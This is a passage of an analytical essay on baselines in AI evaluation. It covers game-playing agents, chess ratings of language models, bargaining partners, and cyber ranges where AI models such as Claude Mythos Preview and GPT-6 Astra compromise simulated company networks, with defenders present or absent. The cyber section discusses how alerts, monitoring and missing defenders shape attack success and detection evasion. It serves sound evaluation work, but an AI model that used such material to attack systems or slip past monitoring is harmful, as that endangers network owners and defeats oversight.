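| Game | Ordinary human score | World record | Dreamer's score | Normalised by ordinary score | Normalised by record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | 2,630 | 1,057,940 | 10,557 | 416% | 1% |
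| Alien | 7,128 | 251,916 | 10,977 | 156% | 4% |
| Assault | 742 | 8,647 | 26,010 | 4,959% | 306% |
| Boxing | 12 | 100 | 100 | 833% | 100% |

Dreamer beats both human baselines in Assault. In Berzerk, it is four times as good as one baseline but only one percent as good as the other. The human record in Boxing is 100, the maximum possible score, so no agent can beat it.

World records are a very demanding baseline, and in some ways an unfair one. A record is somebody's best game, but Toromanoff and colleagues averaged each agent's score over 100 games. Unlike the record holders, the agents also had to play with the game repeating their previous action a quarter of the time, to prevent them from succeeding by memorising a sequence of moves.

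They also found that the score in Asterix drops back to zero when it reaches a million. The human record is exactly one million, so an agent may be unable to beat it however well it plays. The agent in *Learnable Behavior Control* scored 999,999, which counts as a failure.

An agent that outplays a games tester with two hours' practice has achieved an interesting result, but beating the record is much harder. Calling both results "superhuman" hides that difference, and an evaluator who has both baselines can easily report both.

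### OpenAI Five and the public

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five defend their bases, and each player controls a character called a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a team of agents, OpenAI Five, to play it. The agents learned mostly through self-play, and a fifth of their games were against older versions of themselves.

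OpenAI Five played a restricted version of the game, with 17 heroes instead of the usual 117. OpenAI also removed a few items that let a player control several units at once. The agents relied on hand-written rules to buy items and to choose the order in which heroes improved their abilities. These rules may have held the agents back, but the smaller choice of heroes probably hurt the professionals more. Much of their experience was with heroes and combinations they couldn't use, while OpenAI Five had trained for the restricted game.

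Its results against professional teams improved over time:

| Date | Opponent | OpenAI Five's results |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 win, 2 losses |
| August 2018 | Pain Gaming | 1 loss |
| August 2018 | Chinese Legends | 1 loss |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 wins |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 wins |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3 wins |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 wins |

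Two wins over OG are weak evidence on their own, because the method used earlier for perfect records gives a lower bound of only 22 percent on the true win rate. The 12 straight wins since October are stronger evidence. The same method gives a lower bound of 78 percent if we treat all the opponents as a single opponent, but only for the restricted game.

Berner and colleagues recognised that beating the champions once did not prove that OpenAI Five could handle every strategy people might try. To find out whether players could consistently exploit it, they opened it to the public for four days in April 2019. It won 99.4 percent of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games between them.

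Human players abandoned 3,140 of the games that OpenAI Five won, sometimes just after the teams had chosen their heroes. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins, which is fair in most cases because players often quit when they are losing. Excluding these games lowers the win rate only slightly, to 99.0 percent. But the players had little reason to continue with nothing at stake, and more than 40 percent of the games ended before they had tried everything they could.

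The teams also had little opportunity to learn, since each played just over two games on average. At least one team won more than once, which might mean that it had found a weakness, or just that it was good. The public test was a much broader search for weaknesses than a match against one professional team, but a much shallower one than the attacks on KataGo.

OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions and almost everyone else, but a later experiment showed that the same training method could produce a much stronger agent. OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game, using about a fifth as much computing power. Within two months, Rerun was winning more than 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Rerun may just have been a better player, so this result does not show that OpenAI Five had a particular flaw.

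### AlphaStar plays anonymously

In January 2019, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, easily beat professional players. But PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster* points out that AlphaStar played only one of the game's three races (types of army), under conditions more favourable to it than those in later tests.

For the later tests, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained an agent for each race (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). The agents had to move a camera around the map to see details, as people do, and could take only a limited number of actions per minute. A professional player approved these constraints. The agents then played on Battle.net, the game's official online service, which chose their opponents and maps. According to Google DeepMind (2019), they played on the same maps and under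 the same conditions as human players.

Each final agent played 30 games, starting from the rating of an earlier version that had played 60. All three reached Grandmaster, the highest league, and were rated above 99.8 percent of ranked players. That is a very strong result, but weaker than the January matches might have led people to expect. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* put AlphaStar in the top 0.15 percent of about 90,000 players in the region, so more than 100 people could have ranked above it. The Protoss agent was rated 6,275 and the Zerg agent 5,835, so testing Protoss alone would have made AlphaStar look better.

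AlphaStar's opponents did not know they were playing it. Players in Europe could opt in to a possible match against it, but AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, the games site Rock Paper Shotgun explains. Anonymity kept people from changing their usual style to beat a computer, which made the rating a good estimate of how AlphaStar would do against ordinary opponents. It also made it very hard for anyone to study AlphaStar's habits and exploit them in a later game. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not directly measure how well the agents would resist exploitation by repeat opponents.

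AlphaStar's developers did look for weaknesses during training. They trained "exploiters" solely to beat the current main agents, which then learned from those defeats. This may have removed many flaws that ordinary self-play would have missed. But the exploiters and the main agents all began by imitating human games, so they may have shared some blind spots. A professional who knew which account was AlphaStar's and could play it a hundred times would have been a much tougher test than 30 strangers.

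## Language-model agents rated against random players and each other

AlphaStar earned its rating against human players on a public ladder, so anyone who played StarCraft could tell roughly how good it was. Researchers who test language models on games rarely have such a ladder, so they must choose the opponents themselves. Most use one of three designs or combine them.

| Opponents | What a top score supports | What it leaves open |
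|---|---|---|
| A random or simple scripted player | The agent can follow the rules and finish off an opponent that barely resists | How far above that level it is |
| Other language models | It is the best of the models entered | Whether any of them plays well |
| Engines of known strength | Roughly where it would rank among the players who set the engine's rating | How it would do against someone who studies its weaknesses |

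### Chess against a player that moves at random

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) used the first design and then the third. Each model first played 30 games as black against a program that picks legal moves at random. On its turn, a model could view the board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost the game if it kept sending invalid replies. A game that reached 100 moves was a draw, which counted as half a win.

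Of the 44 models on the main chart, only reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, scored above 50 percent. The non-reasoning models' scores had little to do with how well they played chess. They lost 72 percent of their games because they failed to follow the instructions, and the random player checkmated them in only 2.8 percent. Nearly all the rest were draws.

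Small changes to the test format also had a large effect on scores. At its low reasoning setting, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 73 percent in the standard test. It scored 97 percent when the researchers put the board and the legal moves in the prompt, so that it only had to choose a move. The opponent and, presumably, the model's knowledge of chess were the same in both tests.

A high score is harder to attribute to the format, but it is still a poor measure of strength. OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, won all 30 games against the random player. By the method used earlier for perfect records, it is at least 390 Elo points stronger than that player, but the result sets no upper limit.

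### The same models against an engine

A few of the best models then played Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable skill. Level 1 plays roughly like someone rated 250 on Chess.com, and each level above that adds about 125 points. Kolasani and colleagues also ran 1,000 games between the random player and each of the four lowest levels, which gave the random player a rating of about −122.

Against the random player, o3 at its low setting and o4-mini at its high setting both scored at least 90 percent. Against the engine, o3 earned a rating of 758, above the Chess.com average of 611, while o4-mini rated below that average. Based on these estimates, o3 would score at least 70 percent against o4-mini.

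Rating o3 from its games against the random player would also have badly underestimated it. At the low setting, it won 27 of its 30 games and drew three, for a score of 95 percent. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of 512 points, which would put o3 at about 390. Its rating from the engine games was nearly 370 points higher, so a few failures to finish off a very weak opponent can greatly lower the estimate of a player's skill.

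The engine results don't fit a single rating perfectly either. o3 scored 72 percent against level 5 and 3 percent against level 10. With the researchers' 35-point allowance for always playing black, the first result alone implies a rating near 950 and the second alone a rating near 805. Both are above o3's overall rating of 758, so it must have scored less than the formula predicts against some of the weaker levels. One possible reason is that running out of time counted as a loss at this stage of the evaluation, which lowers a model's score most in games it would otherwise have won.

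The random player was a sensible choice when the project began in 2024. According to the project's *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, most models could barely compete with it then, and the team added the engine after reasoning models had learned to follow the instructions and play better chess.

### A league of language models

Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform that Google DeepMind launched with the competition site Kaggle in 2025, uses the second design. Plomecka and colleagues ran their ten-game ratings and the scheduler described earlier on this platform. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* states that specialised engines such as Stockfish "would beat every frontier model without a doubt".

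*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in chess in February 2026. By November, Gemini 3 Flash was twelfth in the chess ratings that Plomecka and colleagues published. Many stronger models had joined, and its own play probably hadn't got any worse.

In each game's list, the weakest model has a rating of 0 and the others are rated relative to it. In chess, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is at 0 and Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1,648. That number is only the gap between the two models, so it does not show that Gemini 4 Carbon plays as well as a decent club player with the same rating. In checkers, Grok 4.3 is at 0, although its chess rating is 596.

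A pool like this is closed, because every rating in it comes from games between its members. Suppose it has three models with true strengths of 1,600, 1,500 and 1,400 on a human rating scale, and the organisers then introduce a confusing new prompt that makes every model 300 points weaker.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strength before | 1,600 | 1,500 | 1,400 |
| True strength after | 1,300 | 1,200 | 1,100 |
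| Published rating before | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Published rating after | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Score against an engine rated 1,500, before | 64% | 50% | 36% |
| Score against the same engine, after | 24% | 15% | 9% |

The published ratings stay the same because, as noted earlier, the Elo formula uses only differences, and

(*R*_A − 300) − (*R*_B − 300) = *R*_A − *R*_B.

Model A still scores 64 percent against B and 76 percent against C, so no number of extra games within the pool would reveal the decline, but a few dozen games against the engine would. Games within the pool would also fail to show an improvement if every model gained 300 points.

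Game Arena has a partial safeguard. When new models join the overall leaderboard, Plomecka and colleagues hold the average rating of 15 unchanged older entries constant, and they treat a model with a new scaffold as a new entry. Because a stored model's ability doesn't change, the older entries give a fixed point of comparison, and we can tell that the newest models are better than last year's. But we can't tell from the ratings how well any of them would play against people.

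The overall leaderboard also combines results from ten games into one rating. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal ratings in the first release, 247 and 243, but Opus won their matches in every board game except chess, while Sol won at poker and bargaining.

### Balancing a game with weak players

A closed pool can mislead people even when they aren't trying to rank agents. *RuleSmith* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to make a small war game fair. The game's two sides, the Empire and the Nomads, have different abilities. Language models play both sides many times, and an optimisation program adjusts 12 numbers in the rules, such as the damage from an attack or the cost of a new unit, until each side wins about half the time.

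The resulting rules are fair for players like these. If the Nomads have a very strong strategy that neither model finds, the win rate will still be near 50 percent, but the game will become unfair once someone finds it. The models' play is also partly scripted. A written guide recommends actions for each situation, and when a model's answer is missing or illegal, the game substitutes a legal action from a fixed order of preference that starts with attacking.

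Beating a random player every time would only rule out complete incompetence in a model. In chess, o4-mini came close to doing so and was still weaker than the average Chess.com user. Tests with people and with different models are better because they introduce strategies that the original players may have missed. *RuleSmith* includes both, but it had only small groups of human players and describes the evidence as preliminary.

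### Four chess ratings for one model

The website chessbenchllm combines the second and third designs. Language models play both one another and anchors with fixed ratings. According to the site, the anchors include Maia, a family of neural networks that imitate human players of particular levels, and a stronger engine called Eubos. These anchors' ratings come from thousands of games on Lichess.

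The random player is also an anchor, but its rating of 400, the lowest Lichess allows, is only a convention. It has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games on the site, and 70 of the language-model entries are rated below it. Many of those models probably lost by forfeit, since a second illegal move ends the game.

Another rating comes from Game Arena's first chess contest in 2025, after which Chessdom reported that the organisers had given o3 an estimated human rating of 1,686. That makes at least four published chess ratings for o3:

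| List | Opponents | What fixes the scale | o3's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM CHESS | An engine at several levels | Chess.com estimates for each level | 758 |
| Game Arena, 2025 | Other language models | An estimated human rating | 1,686 |
| Game Arena, November 2026 | Other language models | The weakest model is at 0 | 931 |
| chessbenchllm | Engines and language models | Lichess ratings of the engines | 1,334 |

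o3 did not lose 755 points of skill between the two Game Arena lists, which simply use different scales. The first and last rows should be easier to compare, since engines with human-based ratings fix both scales, but they still differ by 576 points. Chess.com and Lichess ratings aren't interchangeable. The tests also differ, because chessbenchllm gives a model the history of the game and LLM CHESS does not, and the LLM CHESS rating is for o3's low reasoning setting.

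Differences within one list are safer to use, and they show rapid progress. Gemini 4 Carbon is 717 points ahead of o3 in Game Arena's November ratings and 909 points ahead on chessbenchllm. By the Elo formula, it would score at least 98 percent against o3, which was among the best models at chess in 2025. Games against a random player would show almost none of this improvement. On chessbenchllm's figures, o3 would have about an 87 percent chance of winning all 30 games in a 30-game match against the random player, and Gemini 4 Carbon would be practically certain to win them all.

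The anchors also let us compare newer models with human-like play. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models and found that none could beat Maia-1100, a network that plays like an amateur, and that some lost to random play. The best models now rate above Maia-1100, which has a rating of 1,628 on chessbenchllm. Twenty language-model entries are rated higher, and the best ratings for Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra are 2,243 and 1,996, respectively.

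These ratings are still quite uncertain because most models have played few games, each of which can cost several dollars. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 2,243 comes from 13 games and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 2,038 to 2,449. Eubos, the top anchor, may also be too strong to help much, since it has won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other.

The site's creator predicts that language models would perform below these ratings against people, who are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses. An engine of known strength solves the closed-pool problem, but a fixed engine doesn't adapt to its opponent between games.

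### Simple programs in a board-game league

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, added a few simple programs to a league of language models playing Eurogames. These are strategy board games, such as Splendor and Ark Nova, in which players build up resources and can score points in several ways. The researchers entered 12 agents, each combining a language model with a scaffold, in three-player matches of ten games.

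An agent's score is the share of its opponents that finish behind it, with half credit for a tie, so finishing second of three scores 50 percent. Three evenly matched agents would also average 50 percent each, although each would finish first in only a third of games. Because the 12 agents play only each other, each time one finishes ahead another finishes behind, and their scores average exactly 50 percent. The best agent scored 76 percent and the worst 16 percent.

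Three programs that don't use language models then played 60 matches each, six per game, against two of the language-model agents at a time:

| Program | Average score | Worst game | Best game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 0.8% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Simple heuristic | 10.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Tree search | 44.6% | 0% | 83.3% |

Each program faced two opponents in each match, 120 in all, so the random player's 0.8 percent means it finished ahead of one of them. Someone who saw only that result could report that language models beat the baseline 99 percent of the time at ten strategy games, and readers would probably imagine very strong players.

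The language-model agents look much weaker against the tree search, a version of Monte Carlo tree search for games with hidden information, which came close to an even share. It scored 83.3 percent in Brass: Birmingham, where only one of the 12 agents did better in the main contest, but it never finished ahead of anyone in Wingspan. The heuristic's results were also uneven, with half of its total coming from Splendor.

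Six matches are too few to say much about any single game, but on average these agents played far better than random and only slightly better than this tree search. Their overall skill is harder to judge. A tree search usually plays better with more time, so the 44.6 percent figure applies only to the version tested. All 1,032 matches in the study were between programs, none of which had a rating from games against people.

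### Games in which random play is hard to beat

A random player is a weak opponent in chess because most legal moves are bad, but no strategy can beat one on average in rock-paper-scissors. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten language models in 22 social games, including rock-paper-scissors and games of deception, so a lead over random play means very different things from game to game.

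If a random player joined a rock-paper-scissors league, the Elo fit would put it near the middle of the table. The game may leave little room for skill unless opponents have habits to exploit, so a typical model rated only a few points above random isn't necessarily bad at it. A chess model with the same lead over random play would be very weak.

The Minority Game, in which players try to pick the less popular option, is similar. If everyone else chooses at random, no choice is better than any other. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model that came last overall in SocialGym, came first in this game. He, Zhou and Sap take results like this as evidence that each game tests a different ability. Another possible explanation is that erratic play helps in a game where being predictable is a disadvantage.

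Skill matters in rock-paper-scissors when opponents are predictable. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, trained a system that takes notes on an opponent after each game and advises a language model on how to play the next one. The opponents were copies of one language model, each following different written instructions. In six-round games, the advised model won an average of 3.28 more rounds than it lost. Against a random player, its expected margin would have been zero.

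The system also earned Elo ratings of 1,590 at rock-paper-scissors and 1,762 at poker, the highest in each league. These ratings come from matches among memory methods, so they show that it learned from earlier games better than the other methods did, not that it plays poker well by human standards.

SocialGym's hidden-role games, such as Werewolves, leave more room to improve on random play. A secret minority tries to avoid detection while the majority tries to identify it through discussion and voting. Random choices are a useful comparison even when no random player takes part. In most of these games, the smallest models were not reliably better than chance at voting for their hidden opponents.

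He and colleagues also calculated how the two sides compare when every player moves at random, because the rules of a game may favour one side. Without that comparison, a model could appear skilled at lying only because the game is easier for the liars.

### Bargaining with an accommodating partner

An opponent that accepts bad deals is weak in a negotiation, even if it is a strong player in other ways. GPT-5-mini was one of the top two models in SocialGym overall, but in the bargaining game it accepted 81 percent of the offers that gave it less than half of the tokens.

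A partner like this can make a greedy agent look like a skilled negotiator. Suppose an agent always demands 70 tokens out of 100 and gets nothing if its partner refuses. If the partner accepts 81 percent of the time, the agent averages about 57 tokens, more than the 50 it would get by always agreeing to an even split. If a tougher partner accepts only 20 percent of the time, the agent averages 14. The greedy agent does better than the fair one only when the partner accepts more than five times in seven. An evaluator could therefore reverse their ranking by changing the partner.

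The scoring can make this inflation harder to notice. In SocialGym's two-player games, the rating depends only on which agent scores higher, so an agent that gets 51 tokens while its partner gets 49 receives the same credit as one that gets 90. Game Arena also converts each bargaining result into a win, a draw or a loss. These ratings are therefore a poor guide to how much an agent would earn when negotiating for someone.

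In SocialGym, every model bargains equally often with each of the other nine, so one accommodating model can't decide the whole ranking. But the ten models are rated only against each other, and if most of them accept low offers, a greedy agent could top the table and then do badly against an experienced human negotiator. A scripted partner that refuses any offer below a set share could serve as an anchor, much as the levels of a chess engine do. An evaluator could raise that share step by step to find out when the agent's demands stop benefiting it.

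## Cyber-attack tests in which nobody defends

In many tests of whether an AI agent can carry out a cyber-attack, nobody responds to the agent, whereas even a bargaining partner that accepts bad deals has to consider each offer.

Evaluators usually run these tests on a cyber range, a simulated network that might include office computers, data servers, and firewalls that control which machines can communicate. The agent starts with limited access and a goal, such as taking control of the whole network. Evaluators record whether it reached the goal, how many steps it completed, or how many machines it took over. The baseline opponent is the network and whoever guards it, so a success rate means little unless we know how well the network was defended.

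### Locks, alarms and guards

A network can have three layers of opposition, and a test can include some of them without the others.

The first is hardening, which defenders do before an attack by installing security updates, requiring strong passwords, and limiting what each user and machine can reach. This can make an attack much harder, but if the network has no other defense, an attacker can try every way in as often as they like because nobody is watching.

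Automated detection software looks for signs of an attack and responds according to set rules, for example by blocking a suspicious program or sending an alert. Endpoint protection, which includes antivirus software, does this on individual computers. A honeypot is a decoy that honest users have no reason to touch, so any contact with it is suspicious. These tools are scripted opponents, and their alerts achieve little if nobody reads them.

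An active defender is a person or program that watches for an attack and responds during it. They can disconnect a machine, cancel a stolen password, or work out what the attacker wants and protect it. Because active defenders can adapt to the attacker, a test range without them has no capable adversary.

The table compares four tests. The UK's AI Security Institute built The Last Ones and Zero Energy. The other two are the ranges that Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* and those that Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built for *AGENTCYBERRANGE*.

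| Test | Hardening | Automated detection | Active defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak | None | None |
| Zero Energy | Strong, with some gaps | Endpoint protection | None |
| Dynamic Cyber Ranges | Varies by network | Monitoring software in the professional scenarios | AI agents, in some runs |
| AgentCyberRange | Deliberately vulnerable | Antivirus software and honeypots in some ranges | A simulated defender in some ranges |

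### The Last Ones

The AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Many of its cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve hidden text (the flag). These test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete all the steps.

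The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, became the first to complete the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so it would probably have done better with a higher one.

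The AI Security Institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, at least once it had access to the network. But the range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alerts. The institute therefore wrote that "we cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

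Ignoring alerts can greatly inflate the success rate measured for such a long attack. Suppose that each of the 32 steps has a 5 percent chance of alerting a defender who then stops the attack at once. An agent that always completes the undefended version would get through all 32 steps only 19 percent of the time (0.95^32). It would succeed 72 percent of the time if the chance were 1 percent per step, and 3 percent of the time if it were 10 percent.

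These figures are invented, and real defenders often miss alerts or respond too late. But we can't determine from the test which figure is closest to the truth. An agent that isn't penalised for triggering alerts has no reason to avoid them, so even its behaviour in the test is a poor guide to how often a defender would catch it.

The institute's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but the model got stuck in the part made up of ordinary computers. The failure was therefore weak evidence about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

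In May the institute tested a newer version of the same model. This version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to the institute's report, quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). No model had completed Cooling Tower before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

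The rise from 3 to 6 completions of The Last Ones is weak evidence of progress. If the two versions were equally good and completed nine of the 20 attempts between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37 percent of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower are stronger evidence.

In its April report, the institute predicted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. It planned to build hardened ranges, including some with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

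### Zero Energy

Zero Energy was the hardest range the institute had built by December 2026. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range took five months to design, build and secure.

According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. A model attacking it therefore had to find a route that the designers didn't know about, rather than one they had planted, as it could in The Last Ones.

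The institute tested three OpenAI models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the typical times and costs, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of runs:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
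| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, but an unrelated technical fault ended it early. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The method used earlier for perfect records puts GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range above 78 percent and GPT-6 Astra's above 76 percent. We therefore can't use success rates to rank the two models, but we can use time and cost, since the newer model typically needed less than half as long and cost less than half as much. The institute had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but both models succeeded on every attempt the first time anyone used it.

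The headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The median run took nearly three times as long.

### The head start and other gaps

A misconfigured router on the range let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over the machines that face the outside world. They still had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that the institute considered them to have effectively started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold.

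This is the most important caveat, because it means the test provides little evidence about whether the models could have broken in from outside. It probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

Zero Energy was hardened and had automated detection and endpoint protection, but no person or AI responded to attacks. Zorz lists other conditions from the institute's technical report that may have made the range easier. The institute turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well on simulated machines, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The goal was also narrow. The models had to gain administrative control of one part of the network, but did not have to avoid detection,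 keep their access for weeks or do any damage.

The range was also much smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. This could make an attack easier, because there is less to search, or harder, because there are fewer mistakes to find.

OpenAI's usual safeguards, which make a model refuse or limit help with hacking, were off during the test. Testing without them makes sense if the aim is to measure what the model can do, but the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released version.

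The models had no internet access, which may have held them back, and better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance might also have improved their results. The institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models can do on this range, but they might do worse against a network with a security team.

### The same model against other targets

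Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also evaluated GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100 percent on Irregular's network attack challenges, compared with 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Zero Energy, however, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The tests differ in many ways, but this looks like another ceiling effect, in which the network challenges were too easy to show a large difference between the two models.

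Irregular also tested evasion, the ability to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent, so the newer model had improved at attacking networks but hardly at all at avoiding detection. An undefended range measures only the ability to attack. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, scores on undefended ranges will rise faster than success against actively defended networks.

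Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The two evaluators probably mean different things by "hardened", which would explain why this finding seems to contradict the Zero Energy result. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices but had missing updates and a badly configured router. The word has no fixed meaning, although OpenAI uses it to define its most serious level of cyber capability.

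### The same networks with and without a defender

The most direct way to measure the effect of a missing defender is to run the same attack with and without one. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did this with an attacker based on Claude Opus 4.6. The defenders were AI agents based on either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on an organisation's own computers.

They began with two networks from an open-source platform called MHBench, with one flag for each machine and an hour for each attack.

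| Network | No defender | One machine defended | Every machine defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Defending a single machine did little to stop the attacker on the larger network, because the attacker could use other machines with the same weaknesses. Defending every machine stopped the attacker completely, whether each machine had its own defender or one agent controlled them all.

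Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write in their introduction that the attacker's success fell from 100 percent to zero on both networks. Their results table shows this only for the smaller network. On the larger network, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags when nobody defended, so its success fell from 67 percent to zero.

But we should be careful about the zero on the larger network, because the defenders blocked so many connections that every server became unreachable. A real company could hardly do this for long, since its staff and customers need those servers. The results table records flags, time and cost, but not whether the servers could still do their normal work.

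The paper's measure of defensive success is also misleading. It is the share of flags that the attacker failed to capture, including those it would have missed with no defender. In one run on the larger network, the defender guarded a machine that the attacker never reached. The attacker captured 20 flags, the same number as with no defender, but the table lists a 33 percent success rate for the defence. In another run, the attacker captured 21 flags, one more than with no defender, and the defence's listed success rate is still 30 percent.

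### Two professional scenarios

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then used two more realistic scenarios from CYBER RANGES, a company that provides training exercises to military and government clients. One simulates a technology company, and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency with connected networks. The researchers counted how many machines the attacker fully controlled.

| Scenario | Defender | Time | Machines taken over |
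|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Technology company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | None, first session | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Two organisations | None, all sessions | about 48 h | all 15, plus one more |
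| Two organisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

In the technology company, the attack took about three times as long against the Opus defender, and the attacker took over 6 machines instead of 11. It still gained control of the company's central user accounts. The lower machine count is weak evidence that the defender helped, because the attacker also took over only 6 machines in the first undefended session, although some workstations crashed in that session, so it may not be a fair comparison. The longer attack time is better evidence.

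The alias2-mini defender made no difference to the number of machines lost. It noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for the Opus defender, but it did not change the passwords that mattered. After four hours it accidentally locked itself out of its own machine. So a test with an active defender can still give the attacker an easy opponent.

In the scenario with two organisations, the attacker took over no machines in either defended run. The researchers call this complete prevention, but the defended runs were much shorter than the undefended one. The undefended attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over all 16 machines, while the researchers stopped the defended runs after about seven and five hours because the attacker was making no progress. The undefended attacker had taken over only three machines in its first four hours, so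 a fair comparison over similar lengths of time is closer to three against zero than to 16 against zero.

The alias2-mini result in this scenario is particularly hard to credit to the defender, which never detected the attack and put some of its firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the network's firewalls. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that the network's existing hardening stopped the attacker. This was in effect another short undefended run, and it ended with no machines lost.

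The Opus defender's own actions contributed more to its result. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later, and the attacker then spent about six hours trying to get back in. But the defender left several weaknesses inside the network that the attacker never got far enough to test.

### How much weight the defended runs can bear

Each defender played each professional scenario only once, for four defended runs in all. By the method used for perfect records, a single failed attack shows only that the attacker's true success rate is below 95 percent. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that defences vary from run to run and that one run is not enough to assess them.

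The defenders also had large advantages. In the professional scenarios, they had a full description of the network, administrator passwords for every machine, access to the monitoring software and a 30-minute head start. The attacker had to discover the network for itself. Some of this is realistic, because real defenders know their own networks better than an intruder does. But few organisations would let an AI agent change anything on any machine, and real security teams don't usually get half an hour's warning of an attack.

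The attackers also set off thousands of alerts, even though the researchers had told them to be stealthy. The researchers write that their results probably overstate how well the defenders would detect an attack. A stealthier attacker might have done much better against the same defenders.

According to the abstract, defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55 percent. The 55 percent is apparently the 6 machines lost with the Opus defender divided by the 11 lost without one. The range leaves out the alias2-mini run in which the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines (85 percent) and the runs with a single defended machine, in which the attacker captured 60 to 70 percent of the flags. Someone who read only the abstract would think that any AI defender is a serious obstacle.

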